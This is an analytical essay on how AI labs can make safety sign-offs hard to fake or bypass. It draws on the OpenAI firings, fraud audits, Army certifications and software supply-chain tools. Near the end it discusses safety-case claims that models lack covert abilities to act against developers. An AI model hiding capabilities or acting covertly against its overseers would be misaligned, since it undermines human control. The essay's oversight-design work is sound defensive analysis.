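Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three say this was a pretext to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers.

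Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its policies during that investigation, and he tried to follow them as they were at the time. He wrote separately that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing.

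Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable by humans. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, consulted his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. The department didn't, and she opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

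OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that they had mishandled information beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo OpenAI shared, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, including keeping the promise to let in outside assessors. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The researchers deny leaking to the press.

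Both sides agree that Korbak talked a great deal to METR and that Wang opened the email. They disagree about whether this broke the rules at the time, and whether the rules were the real reason for the firings. OpenAI has published neither the rules nor the specific accusations, so outsiders can't settle either question. In the meantime, people have tended to judge by what they already thought of the company. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treat the firings as proof that labs can't police themselves, but they help AI whistleblowers and are hardly neutral. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, said he had no firm opinion because he didn't know what the researchers had shared or with whom.

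Neither side says OpenAI fired anyone for asking whether a model had been approved. An engineer who asks the safety group that question is talking to colleagues, so no confidential information leaves the company. But this difference may not reassure her. Wang took the firings to mean "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". If other employees see them the same way, they may keep quiet about much smaller concerns.

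The letter says that this is already happening and that former colleagues are afraid. Three people who have just lost their jobs may well hear from frightened friends, but they have an interest in the claim and can't see how most of the staff feel. OpenAI's employees were willing to speak up as a group before the firings. By the letter's count, 394 of them had signed a petition in favour of slowing the development of the most advanced AI. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than questioning your manager alone.

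Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, it could have frightened their colleagues less by saying what the rule was. When people don't know what is forbidden, cautious ones also avoid things that are allowed. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could do that without conceding anything about the firings, and it could state in the same document that anyone may ask the safety group to confirm an approval.

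### A lawsuit against xAI

In a lawsuit filed in California in June 2026, Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, says that the company fired him for complaining about safety, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, defied Musk's directives and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted for the chatbot Grok. Kim says Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. He is suing xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Neither company had responded when Reuters published its report.

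A complaint gives only one side's version, and Kim is asking for money. He also now runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose cause the story supports. The timing he describes is suggestive, but a company could have unrelated reasons to fire someone that week.

If Kim's account is true, his problem was with Ba, who stood between him and senior leaders. Leaders who heard about safety at xAI from Ba would have had a secondhand report, and Kim's presentation would have given them another source. An employee in that position can be on excellent terms with his own team and the chief executive and still lose his job, because his supervisor can dismiss him.

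### What psychological safety can and can't do about false claims

Psychological safety makes it easier to check a claim of approval. In the earlier example of 1,000 releases, about 5% of the approvals an engineer heard from her manager were false. Suppose she values catching a false one at 100 points, so asking the safety group gains her about 5 points on average. If her manager will sulk for a week, and she counts that as a loss of 10 points, she won't ask. But she will if he'll say "good idea, let me know what they tell you" and the loss is only 1 point. A lab could catch most honest mistakes just by making it normal to ask.

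But an engineer who feels safe questioning her manager still has to think of doing so. About half of the obedient nurses in Hofling's experiment never noticed the overdose, so encouragement from a kind manager would not have made them object to it. Psychological safety might even make an engineer less watchful. One statement in Edmondson's 1999 survey was that no one on the team would deliberately undermine the respondent's efforts. An engineer who strongly agrees with that will see little reason to question her manager's word, even though she feels safe doing so.

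The person who answers her needs protection too. By Murati's account, the general counsel contradicted Altman. A junior member of the safety group who knows a powerful executive wants the launch may instead give a vague answer or say he'll look into it. Edmondson described the climate in her hospital units as "very much a local phenomenon" that depended on particular managers and doctors. A friendly launch team can't make the safety group feel safe, and neither team can protect anyone from an executive several levels above both.

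A determined liar can exploit all this. He can make his claim to the person least likely to check it, promise to send the paperwork later, or say he will take responsibility. He can also ask for discretion, which makes consulting a colleague feel like a breach of trust. The surveys provide no evidence about such people, because they cover how teams usually behave, and most managers aren't lying about approvals.

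Labs could learn more than these surveys show by asking staff about the last approval they acted on, including who told them about it and whether they confirmed it with anyone else. Asking whether they would confirm a doubtful approval is nearly useless, for the reasons that Hofling's questionnaire showed. The safety group could then compare the answers with its own record of how many people had asked it for confirmation. The lab should also look at which teams didn't return the survey, since the people most afraid to question a manager may also be afraid to answer it.

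## Do signatures and certificates keep people honest?

A lab that doesn't want to depend on engineers questioning their managers could require the managers to sign their claims. Asking for a signature takes almost no effort, and most people would rather not put their name to a lie. Psychologists have tested whether signing makes people more honest, and armies and companies have a lot of experience with people signing false statements.

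### Signing at the top of the form

Most forms ask for a signature at the end, after any lies have already been written. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported that people were more honest if they signed at the top. The proposed explanation was that signing first makes people think about ethics before they are tempted to lie.

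In two laboratory experiments, participants did a set of puzzles, then filled in a form like a tax return with their earnings and travel expenses. The researchers paid them whatever they claimed, but secretly knew how many puzzles each person had solved. Those who signed at the top of the form cheated less than those who signed at the bottom. In a third experiment, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported the mileage on their odometers. Those who signed at the top reported about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom.

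Researchers cited the paper hundreds of times, and governments tried the idea on their own forms. Then three researchers, one of whom had worked on the original paper, ran five new experiments and found no effect. They invited the other original authors to help repeat the first laboratory experiment, with 1,235 people instead of 101. All seven published the results in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020).

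The effect vanished in the repeat experiment. In the original, the two groups' claimed scores differed by 1.05 standard deviations. If both groups follow a bell curve, the typical person who signed at the bottom claimed a higher score than about 85% of those who signed at the top. In the repeat, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations, which lowers that figure to about 52%, where 50% would mean no difference.

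Kristal and colleagues also noticed that, before the experiment began, the insurance customers who would sign at the bottom had an average of about 75,000 miles on their odometers, compared with 60,000 for the others. Random assignment of so many people should have made the two averages almost equal. The gap was about six times as large as the effect the experiment was supposed to have found.

In August 2021 the behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada showed that the insurance data were fabricated. For example, about as many customers had supposedly driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and almost nobody had driven more than 50,000, whereas real drivers cluster around a typical distance. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021, according to a note by Mazar on her own work in *Living #100* (2023). Dan Ariely, the author who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied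 fabricating them. In 2023 Data Colada alleged tampering in the data from the first laboratory experiment too.

A lab therefore has no good reason to care where on a release form the signature goes. Kristal and colleagues deliberately left open whether a signature is better than none. Two experiments found no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing. An unpublished experiment by the original team found that people who signed first cheated less than people who didn't sign, and other laboratory studies have found that a pledge of honesty made in advance can help. But in the large replication, 56% of the people who signed at the bottom cheated, with at most $42 at stake.

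These experiments mostly measure whether signing makes people feel a stronger duty to be honest. The participants had little reason to fear that anyone would check, or that a lie would affect them after the experiment. A manager's signature on a release could matter more because his colleagues know who he is, but only if somebody might look at it.

### More training than there were days

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) examines what US Army officers do when they have to certify more work than they have time for. Wong and Gerras are retired officers who worked at the Army War College, which published the study.

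According to an earlier War College count, company commanders in 2002 had 256 days a year available for training and 297 days of mandatory training. Unless a commander combined sessions, he could complete at most 86% of it, so if he certified all of it, he would be falsely certifying at least 41 days' worth. In 2012 the Army's inspector general looked at 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all the required training and paperwork in their preparation cycle.

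Wong and Gerras wanted to know what the officers had been reporting. They talked with scores of them, from captains at Fort Benning and Fort Lee to former brigade commanders, and with Pentagon staff who received the reports. Many began by insisting that they had never filed a false report. After about 20 minutes, they would start using phrases like "checking the box" and then give examples.

One captain described nine-soldier squads that sent their smartest member to take an online course nine times, to get a certificate for each soldier. Another was in a combat zone when he had to deliver quarterly training on preventing sexual assault. His unit radioed the platoons and told them not to touch girls.

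The Army also requires officers to have regular counselling sessions with their superiors. The officer, the superior and a more senior officer all sign or initial a form to confirm that the sessions took place. The Army receives tens of thousands of these forms a year, but Wong and Gerras say that the quarterly sessions hardly ever happen. People invent the dates, avoiding weekends. Three signatures are no more reliable than one here, because all three people know that the form is false.

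The first false signature may bother an officer a little. After enough of them, Wong and Gerras argue, he stops seeing it as a question of honesty and signs to get the form through the system. Ticking a box on a screen is easier than lying to his commander's face, and the requirement often seems stupid, so a false answer feels like fair resistance. The staff at the Pentagon didn't believe the figures, and one of them said he used to send in inaccurate data himself.

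Even if nobody believes the reports, they do harm by putting honest officers at a disadvantage. A commander who truthfully reported that 85% of his soldiers had completed a course would look worse than all the others who reported 100%, and the Army was shrinking at the time, so officers were competing to stay in.

It is harder to tell whether people who lie about trivial things go on to lie about important ones. Some officers said they didn't. They said reports of enemy contact and requests to evacuate casualties were prompt and accurate because everyone knew what they were for. But officers disagreed about what was trivial. Some would keep quiet about a weapon fired by accident, which others considered a serious breach of discipline. One captain falsified how far a lieutenant had been standing from a bomb so that nobody would order him evacuated for a possible brain injury. The captain thought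 he was protecting his soldiers, who would otherwise have had no leader.

This evidence can't show how often officers lie. Wong and Gerras didn't sample officers at random, and they didn't check the officers' reports against what they had done, as the Copenhagen researchers did with surgical checklists. They may also have quoted the most striking stories. But the officers were admitting to something that embarrassed them, and the count of training days makes it nearly certain that many certificates were false. A 1970 War College study had already found inaccurate reporting throughout the Army.

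Wong and Gerras recommend that the Army cut the number of requirements and accept honest reports of 85% compliance. They also recommend saving officers' signatures for serious matters and checking minor ones by sampling or auditing. One such minor matter was whether an officer had started a feedback survey within the past three years. Officers had to attest to this, though a computer could easily have looked it up.

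### How an auditor asks a bank

Auditors have long experience with false certificates, and they don't rely on conscience to prevent them. If a company claims to have €50 million in the bank, its auditor asks the bank to confirm it, because a dishonest finance director could sign a false declaration or forge the company's copy of the bank statement.

She chooses which accounts to check, makes sure she has the right address, and writes to someone at the bank who would know the balance. She can leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in, which is better evidence than a "yes" to a figure she supplied, though fewer people reply. She sends the request herself, and the bank answers her directly. When the reply comes, she checks that it came from the address she wrote to, identifies the person who signed it, and includes her original request.

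The auditor deals with the bank directly so that the finance director cannot change the question or the answer. If the bank sends its reply to the company, she asks the bank to send it again, to her. If she hears nothing, or gets an answer only by telephone, she has to find other evidence, for example by viewing the balance on the bank's secure website.

### A forged letter at Parmalat

The Italian dairy company Parmalat claimed that a Cayman Islands subsidiary, Bonlat, had €3.95 billion in an account at Bank of America at the end of 2002. The account didn't exist. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Bonlat's auditors had certified its accounts on the basis of a forged confirmation, according to the commission's summary of its complaint, *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*. Storelli's *Corporate Governance Failures* reports that Fausto Tonna, Parmalat's former finance chief, said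 the company had chosen Bank of America at random and created the account with a scanner, a computer and a printer.

The auditors, Grant Thornton's Italian firm, had prepared a request to the bank. About three months later a letter on Bank of America stationery appeared, dated 6 March 2003, confirming the accounts. American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal* reported soon after Parmalat collapsed that it was unclear whether the auditors had posted the request themselves or let Bonlat do so. If they left it to Bonlat, its staff could have kept the request and written the answer themselves.

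In December 2003, under pressure from Italy's market regulator, Grant Thornton asked the bank again. The bank replied in a three-line fax that it had no account for Bonlat and that the letter of 6 March was false, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*. Parmalat was insolvent before the end of the month. The auditors could have got the same answer in the spring, before investors bought hundreds of millions of euros of new Parmalat bonds.

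Direct confirmation would not have helped if the auditors were part of the fraud. Another former finance chief accused two Grant Thornton partners of advising Parmalat to set up Bonlat. The partners, whom police arrested at the end of 2003, denied fraud.

### A true answer at Wirecard

At Wirecard, a German payments company, the auditors wrote to a third party, got a true answer and let the company explain it away.

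Wirecard said it kept large sums in escrow accounts, in which a trustee holds money for other people. The trustee was Citadelle, a small firm in Singapore, and the money was supposedly at a Singapore bank, OCBC. Wirecard's accounts showed about €150 million there. In February 2016 the auditors, EY, asked Citadelle to confirm the balances. In late March Citadelle's director, R Shanmugaratnam, replied that the firm held no money for Wirecard or any of its subsidiaries.

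EY then asked Wirecard to "clarify the matter", according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). Wirecard's head of accounting, Stephan von Erffa, replied that the trustee had meant only "direct cash", not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow because two departments at Citadelle were working on it. The second confirmation arrived the same day. Singapore prosecutors said that Shanmugaratnam had copied its wording from a document that Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer, had sent him, according to Alkhatib's *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard* (2026).

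EY had asked the right kind of question, but it should have taken the surprising answer back to Shanmugaratnam, without telling Wirecard, and to OCBC. People with first-hand knowledge said that EY didn't check with the bank from 2016 to 2018 and relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. EY has said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws obliged it to rely on the trustee, but it could have treated money it couldn't confirm as unconfirmed. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there, Fortune (2020) reported.

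Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, after disclosing that €1.9 billion didn't exist. EY called it an elaborate fraud, involving several parties around the world, that even the most robust audit might have missed. EY's defence is partly fair, because a confirmation proves little if the person giving it is part of the fraud. Shanmugaratnam signed 13 false letters covering more than €1.1 billion, and in January 2026 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). He is appealing. The trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, is still going on in Munich. Braun says he was a victim of the fraud, a claim the judges have called baseless, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). They plan to give their verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's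 *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

Shanmugaratnam's brother, who ran another Singapore company, also signed letters to Wirecard. He got four weeks in jail for failing to use reasonable diligence, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence* (2024). His offence amounted to an empty sign-off, and prosecutors didn't have to prove that he meant to deceive anyone.

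### What the American standard now requires

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of companies listed in the United States, rewrote its rules on third-party confirmations in *AS 2310* (2023). The standard requires auditors themselves to choose what to confirm, send the requests and receive the answers. For cash held by third parties, they must either get a confirmation or look directly at records kept by a knowledgeable outsider. They may send requests through another firm, such as an electronic confirmation service, unless the audited company could override that firm's safeguards.

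The PCAOB also bars auditors from relying solely on "negative" confirmations, in which the bank replies only if it disagrees. Silence could mean that the bank agrees or that nobody opened the letter. A lab makes the mistake of relying on silence if it treats a model as approved unless the safety group objects by Friday.

These rules might not have stopped Wirecard even if they had applied in Germany. Citadelle was a third party that claimed to hold the money, so an auditor might have thought its letter was enough. But the standard also tells auditors to consider whether the person confirming has reasons to mislead them, and to take account of contradictory information, which would include a letter denying that the money exists.

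The new rules cover financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, so it is too early to know whether they reduce fraud. Auditors, like anyone else, can skip a procedure if nobody checks on them. The old standard already required them to keep control of confirmations, but PCAOB inspectors kept finding that some hadn't (Federal Register, 2023).

### When the chief executive has to sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act created the PCAOB and requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports personally. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that it contains no material falsehood as far as they know, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison.

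Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after 2002, American companies manipulated earnings less through accounting estimates, such as how many customers wouldn't pay. But they did it more through real decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to reach a quarterly target. This suggests that executives became more careful about what they signed, but not much keener to give investors a true picture.

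The signature may not have caused even that. The same act created a new regulator for auditors and tightened the rules on internal controls, and the scandals had frightened boards and investors. A simple comparison of the years before and after can't separate these causes.

In the summer of 2002, regulators ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found that investors barely reacted. Hirtle (2006) found that the shares of bank holding companies rose when their chief executives certified, perhaps because outsiders find banks' accounts especially hard to judge. Both studies measured whether investors thought the accounts were more accurate, not whether they were.

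Prosecutors have also found the certificates hard to use, because they have to prove that the executive knew the report was false. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to stand trial on such a charge. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. Many executives now ask their subordinates to sign similar statements first. This can uncover problems if the subordinates look for them, but otherwise the chief executive is only relaying approvals from people who did not check.

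### What to sign, and how often

A signature is most useful when it makes a claim easy to check. "All safety requirements met" is nearly useless on a release form, because a reader can't tell what the signer looked at. A much better statement for a manager to sign would be "The Safety Advisory Group recommended release of this version on 4 March, and I have read its decision." An engineer can check that with one message to the group. If it is false, the manager will also have trouble claiming that he misspoke or that the engineer misheard. Singapore's courts could convict Shanmugaratnam because he had put specific sums and dates in writing.

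The signer also needs a way to report that something wasn't done. The Army's officers had few good ways to do this, so the Army learned little when they reported that something was done. A release form should let a manager write "not done, because we ran out of time", and the lab shouldn't punish that answer more than a false "done".

Asking for more signatures can make each one less reliable, even if everyone has time to do the work. Suppose a lab's auditors can check 20 signed statements a month. If staff sign 100, each has a 20% chance of being checked, but if they sign 1,000, the chance is only 2%. In the earlier example of a manager tempted to invent an approval, lying was no longer worthwhile once the chance of a check exceeded 10%. To keep the chance above 10%, the lab would have to ask for fewer than 200 signatures a month, and it would do better to reserve them for claims that somebody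 has a reason to fake.

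## Review designs that make a sign-off hard to fake or bypass

A precise, signed statement does little good if a release can go ahead without anyone reading it. How the lab organises its reviews determines who has to read the statement and who can stop the launch.

No single design prevents all five ways a sign-off can fail, from invented approvals to releases that skip review, so a lab would have to combine several.

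### The approver tells the release team

The simplest design is for the safety group to send its decision straight to the engineers who release the model. The engineers release nothing until they receive that decision, even if a manager tells them the group approved it.

The engineer gets confirmation directly from the group without asking, so she doesn't have to decide whether to check up on her manager. The group should send refusals to the same people, so that nobody can report a refusal to them as an approval. If they hear nothing, they have to treat the request as refused.

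Direct notice from the review group stops false claims of approval. It also stops false claims of exemption if the group announces exemptions the same way. This takes about one message per decision. Auditors use the same principle when they have banks reply to them directly, but nobody seems to have tested it on AI releases.

Requiring a message from the review group works least well when the launch is urgent and someone promises that the message is on its way, as the caller in Hofling's experiment promised to sign later. The message also proves only that the group approved the model, since reviewers can send it without opening the test report.

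### An exemption register the board can read

A lab can stop most false exemption claims by letting only the safety group grant exemptions, and by making an exemption valid only after the group records it in a register. Each entry gives the model, the reason, the people who decided and an expiry date. An engineer who is told that a model is exempt checks the register, and if there is no entry, the model needs review.

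Limiting who can grant exemptions matters as much as recording them. If the legal department, the head of product and the chief executive can all grant them, a reviewer has to ask all three to be sure that a claimed exemption is false.

The board should be able to read the register too. If Lawrence Mulloy had entered his six O-ring waivers in a register sorted by part, his superiors would have seen them together and could have asked why nobody had fixed the joint. NASA's later remedy, an independent technical authority, may have prevented some bad waivers, but nobody can say how many.

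If a lab makes 200 small updates a year and the group spends 15 minutes on each exemption, the work takes 50 hours a year. The group can save time by exempting a whole class, such as "compressed copies of an approved model, with no new tools, until 30 June", but people will then be tempted to stretch the class to fit their own model. The register also doesn't stop a team from releasing a model without mentioning an exemption.

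### A release system that checks for signatures

A lab can also program its release system to block any model that lacks the required approvals. Software companies already have tools for this, meant to keep attackers from tampering with a program on its way from developers to users.

*in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) describes a framework that checks the whole process of producing software. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and how many of them must sign. Whoever completes a step signs a record of which files went in and which came out. The record identifies each file by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file.

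Before installing the program, the user's computer checks that the owner signed the plan and that the plan hasn't expired. It then checks that the right people signed for every step, and that the files leaving one step match the files entering the next. A project can make a release engineer's sign-off one of the steps. Torres-Arias and colleagues say this would have stopped Microsoft from accidentally releasing development versions of Windows in 2017.

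An AI lab's release plan could require the testing team to sign its results and three members of the safety group to sign the approval. The release system would then compare the approved model's fingerprint with that of the model about to be released. An executive couldn't get a model released just by telling an engineer that the group agreed, because neither of them could supply the signatures. This stops false approvals and skipped reviews, as well as false exemptions if those also need the group's signature.

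To test in-toto, its designers studied 30 attacks and other incidents from 2010 to early 2019. They judged that three real deployments of the framework would have caught 25, 27 and 30 of them. The weakest deployment never required more than one signature for a step and would have missed five attacks in which the attacker had, or may have had, a valid key. Checking the signatures added less than 0.6 seconds to a software installation.

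These results are encouraging, but the designers judged their own system against attacks they already knew about. They also focused mostly on outsiders. They treat a dishonest insider like an attacker with a stolen key, and acknowledge that such a person can sign for a test that never took place, an empty sign-off that the system would accept.

Someone might also sign with another person's key. *SoK* (2024), a survey of these tools, points out that in-toto cannot tie keys to identities. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a service called Sigstore fills this gap by linking short-lived keys to people's existing identities and recording the signatures in a log.

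Most of the effort goes into connecting the system to every route by which a model can reach users. Otherwise, an administrator might copy the model to a server that doesn't check signatures. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of industry guidelines, warns against assuming that software is safe because access settings allow only one route to release, since those settings are "almost impossible to get right and keep right" in practice. It recommends demanding explicit evidence for each piece of software, but notes that this evidence is useless unless somebody inspects it.

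### Approvals for one version and one use

A better approval than "the new model is approved" identifies the model by its fingerprint, lists the safeguards that must be running, and states who may use the model and for what. For example, the safety group might approve "this version, with the biology filter on, for text conversations with paying customers".

Programmers follow similar rules for code. SLSA (2025) added a section on writing and reviewing code in version 1.2 of its guidelines, released that November. At the level that requires two people to agree to each change, both must approve the final version, so any edits made during the review need their approval too. The approval also applies only in one context, so code generally needs another review before it moves to a different project. These rules reflect a consensus among practitioners rather than experimental results.

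Specific approvals prevent a common kind of misleading evidence, where a team tests an early version of a model but releases a later one. They also make it harder to claim that several features were approved when the group approved only one.

Changing a single number among the billions in a model's files produces a new fingerprint, even if the model behaves exactly as before. But someone can turn off a filter or let the model browse the web without changing those files, so the fingerprint stays the same. The lab therefore has to fingerprint the settings too, and decide in advance which changes need fresh approval. If it adjusted the safeguards twice a week and re-approved them each time, the group would have to sign about 100 approvals a year for one model, and would probably soon stop reading them.

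### Reviewers outside the launch chain

Reviewers whose pay or promotion depends on the launch team have a reason to be lenient. A lab can instead have a board committee appoint reviewers, set their pay and decide whether to dismiss them. It can also give them the authority to stop a release, whereas many reviewers can only advise.

An experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence on this. The factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, often at a price below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making them up.

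In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly moved half of 473 plants to a new auditing system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated some of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, and auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of being repeated. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

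Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit 29% of the time. Under the new one, they did so 80% less often, or about 6% of the time. The plants also cut their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better people.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they couldn't tell from the experiment how much each one helped. A lab that copied only the independent appointments might get much less benefit. It is also easier to measure pollution a second time than to recheck a judgment about whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

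Making reviewers independent of the launch team would mostly reduce empty sign-offs and slanted evidence. It wouldn't stop a manager from inventing an approval, since he can misquote an independent reviewer as easily as a friendly one. Besides the expense of salaries, independence can limit what reviewers learn. Reviewers who sit apart from the launch team may not hear informally about a strange test result, and the team may grow careful about what it tells them.

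### Dissent that reaches the board unedited

Before Challenger's last launch, a divided group at Thiokol was described as unanimous. A lab can prevent this by having each reviewer record a separate view and letting anyone who disagrees add a page of their own. The board gets these pages before the release, and nobody in between can shorten them. Because every reviewer has to write something, a chairman can't mistake silence for agreement.

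Having the board read dissent directly helps most when the official evidence is misleading and a junior employee knows it. It also exposes an executive who tells directors that the group agreed when it was divided. Most of the evidence for this design comes from accidents, where investigators already know which objections turned out to be right. There seems to be no experiment showing that it leads boards to make better decisions.

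Reading reviewers' written objections takes directors little time. Ten releases a year with three one-page objections each would add 30 pages. Some directors may not understand the objections, so they need a technical adviser who doesn't work for the chief executive. The bigger danger is that reviewers will write nothing because they fear for their jobs, or object to everything so that nobody can blame them later.

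### Random audits of past sign-offs

A sign-off given without a real review looks complete on paper, so an auditor has to check the underlying work to find it. She picks past releases at random, compares each approval with the test logs, and asks the reviewers what they read. She should pick from a list of all releases, because a list of sign-offs leaves out any release that skipped review.

The Copenhagen researchers found many false ticks this way, and the repeat measurements in Gujarat were also random and unannounced. An auditor can check a random sample instead of every sign-off. If 10% of sign-offs are empty, she has an 88% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰). At two days each, those 20 audits would take 40 working days. A lab with only ten major releases a year could have her check them all.

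Audits come too late to stop a bad release, and they may not deter a chief executive whom nobody can easily punish. They also fail if the auditor reports to someone whose sign-offs she is examining.

### The OpenAI episodes replayed

Suppose that OpenAI had used these designs in 2022 and 2023, and that the witnesses' accounts of the three episodes are accurate. Some of the designs would probably have caught the problem, but others would have made no difference:

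| Design | Three enhancements | India test | Legal exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver reports directly | Yes, if it also wrote to directors | Only if Microsoft's team had to wait for it | Yes |
| Exemption register | No | No | Yes |
| Release system checks signatures | Partly | Only if it covered Microsoft's servers | Yes |
| Approvals name version and use | Yes, if directors saw them | Only if someone compared them with the live product | No |
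| Independent reviewers | No | No | No |
| Dissent goes to the board | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Random audits | Perhaps, later | Probably, later | No |

The directors were told that all three GPT-4 enhancements had been approved, when two had not. A system that checked signatures might have blocked those two, but the directors would still have believed the claim. They needed a list of approved enhancements directly from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Helen Toner got equivalent information by asking for the paperwork.

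Nobody seems to have claimed that the India test was approved, so a design that only verifies claims would have missed it. The release system could have caught it, but Microsoft ran the test on Bing, which a system on OpenAI's servers may not have been able to control. The two companies would have needed a shared rule that neither could give the public access to a model without the DSB's signature. Without that rule, an auditor might have found the test months later by comparing Bing's features with the DSB's approvals.

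The claimed exemption that Mira Murati described under oath, in testimony reported by Harrison Dupré, is the easiest to catch. If only the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) could grant exemptions, she wouldn't have needed to find out what the legal department thought, because the model would have needed review even if the lawyers' opinion had been reported accurately. The New Yorker identified that model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. A register entry naming the model would have settled which one was involved, and might have prevented some confusion in court between GPT-4 Turbo and the India test. A random audit of releases would have found nothing wrong, because Murati sent the model through review anyway.

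In all three cases, other people misreported the DSB's decisions or went around it. None of the witnesses' accounts describes the DSB approving something under pressure, so independent reviewers wouldn't have helped.

This exercise makes the designs look more effective than they are, because it is easy to design a safety gate for a failure that has already happened. An executive who knew about the register might also have tried something else.

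### What labs had adopted by late 2026

None of the three big labs appears to have published a rule requiring its release system to check for signed approvals, or described an exemption register that its board can read. They may have such systems without saying so. SLSA cites Google's Binary Authorization for Borg as a case study of a company using such checks on its own software, but that doesn't show that Google checks for its Launch Review forum's approval before releasing an AI model.

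OpenAI has parts of several designs. Its Safety Advisory Group rules on doubtful exemptions but can't stop a release, though the board's Safety and Security Committee can. The group was already making recommendations before releases by May 2024, according to a letter to Altman from two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan. Employees have to ask for a summary of the group's decisions, which protects a release team less well than sending employees the summary automatically.

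Anthropic has done more about dissent and audits. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive staff's criticisms of each Risk Report, though usually only after the approval. Anthropic also promises the board quarterly updates on reports of possible violations, including unfounded ones.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewers focus on procedure rather than outcomes, so they could find that an approval is missing but might accept one given without a real review. In its Risk Reports, the company must also discuss whether its decisions to let staff use certain new models between reports still seem reasonable. This is useful, but the company is judging its own decisions.

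Anthropic has fairly strict rules for choosing outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. They also shouldn't belong to a team that depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and success. But the reviewers only comment on the report, usually within 30 days, and can't stop a release.

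The law may eventually require labs to adopt some of these review designs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators.

### Safety cases as a basis for release

Some labs want to base decisions on a safety case, so that reviewers would approve an argument instead of a set of test results. Google DeepMind already requires one for some releases, and OpenAI has proposed similar documents for some training runs.

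Anthropic's August Risk Report similarly gives eight main claims to support its conclusion about the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly. Another, supported by four narrower claims, is that severe hidden problems affecting a model's behaviour in general are very unlikely.

When a safety case is divided into separate claims, a specialist can sign for the one claim she understands, a dissenter can say exactly which claim he rejects, and an auditor can pick a claim at random and examine its evidence. If the safety case also names the model version and its intended use, reviewers can see when a change has made part of the argument out of date.

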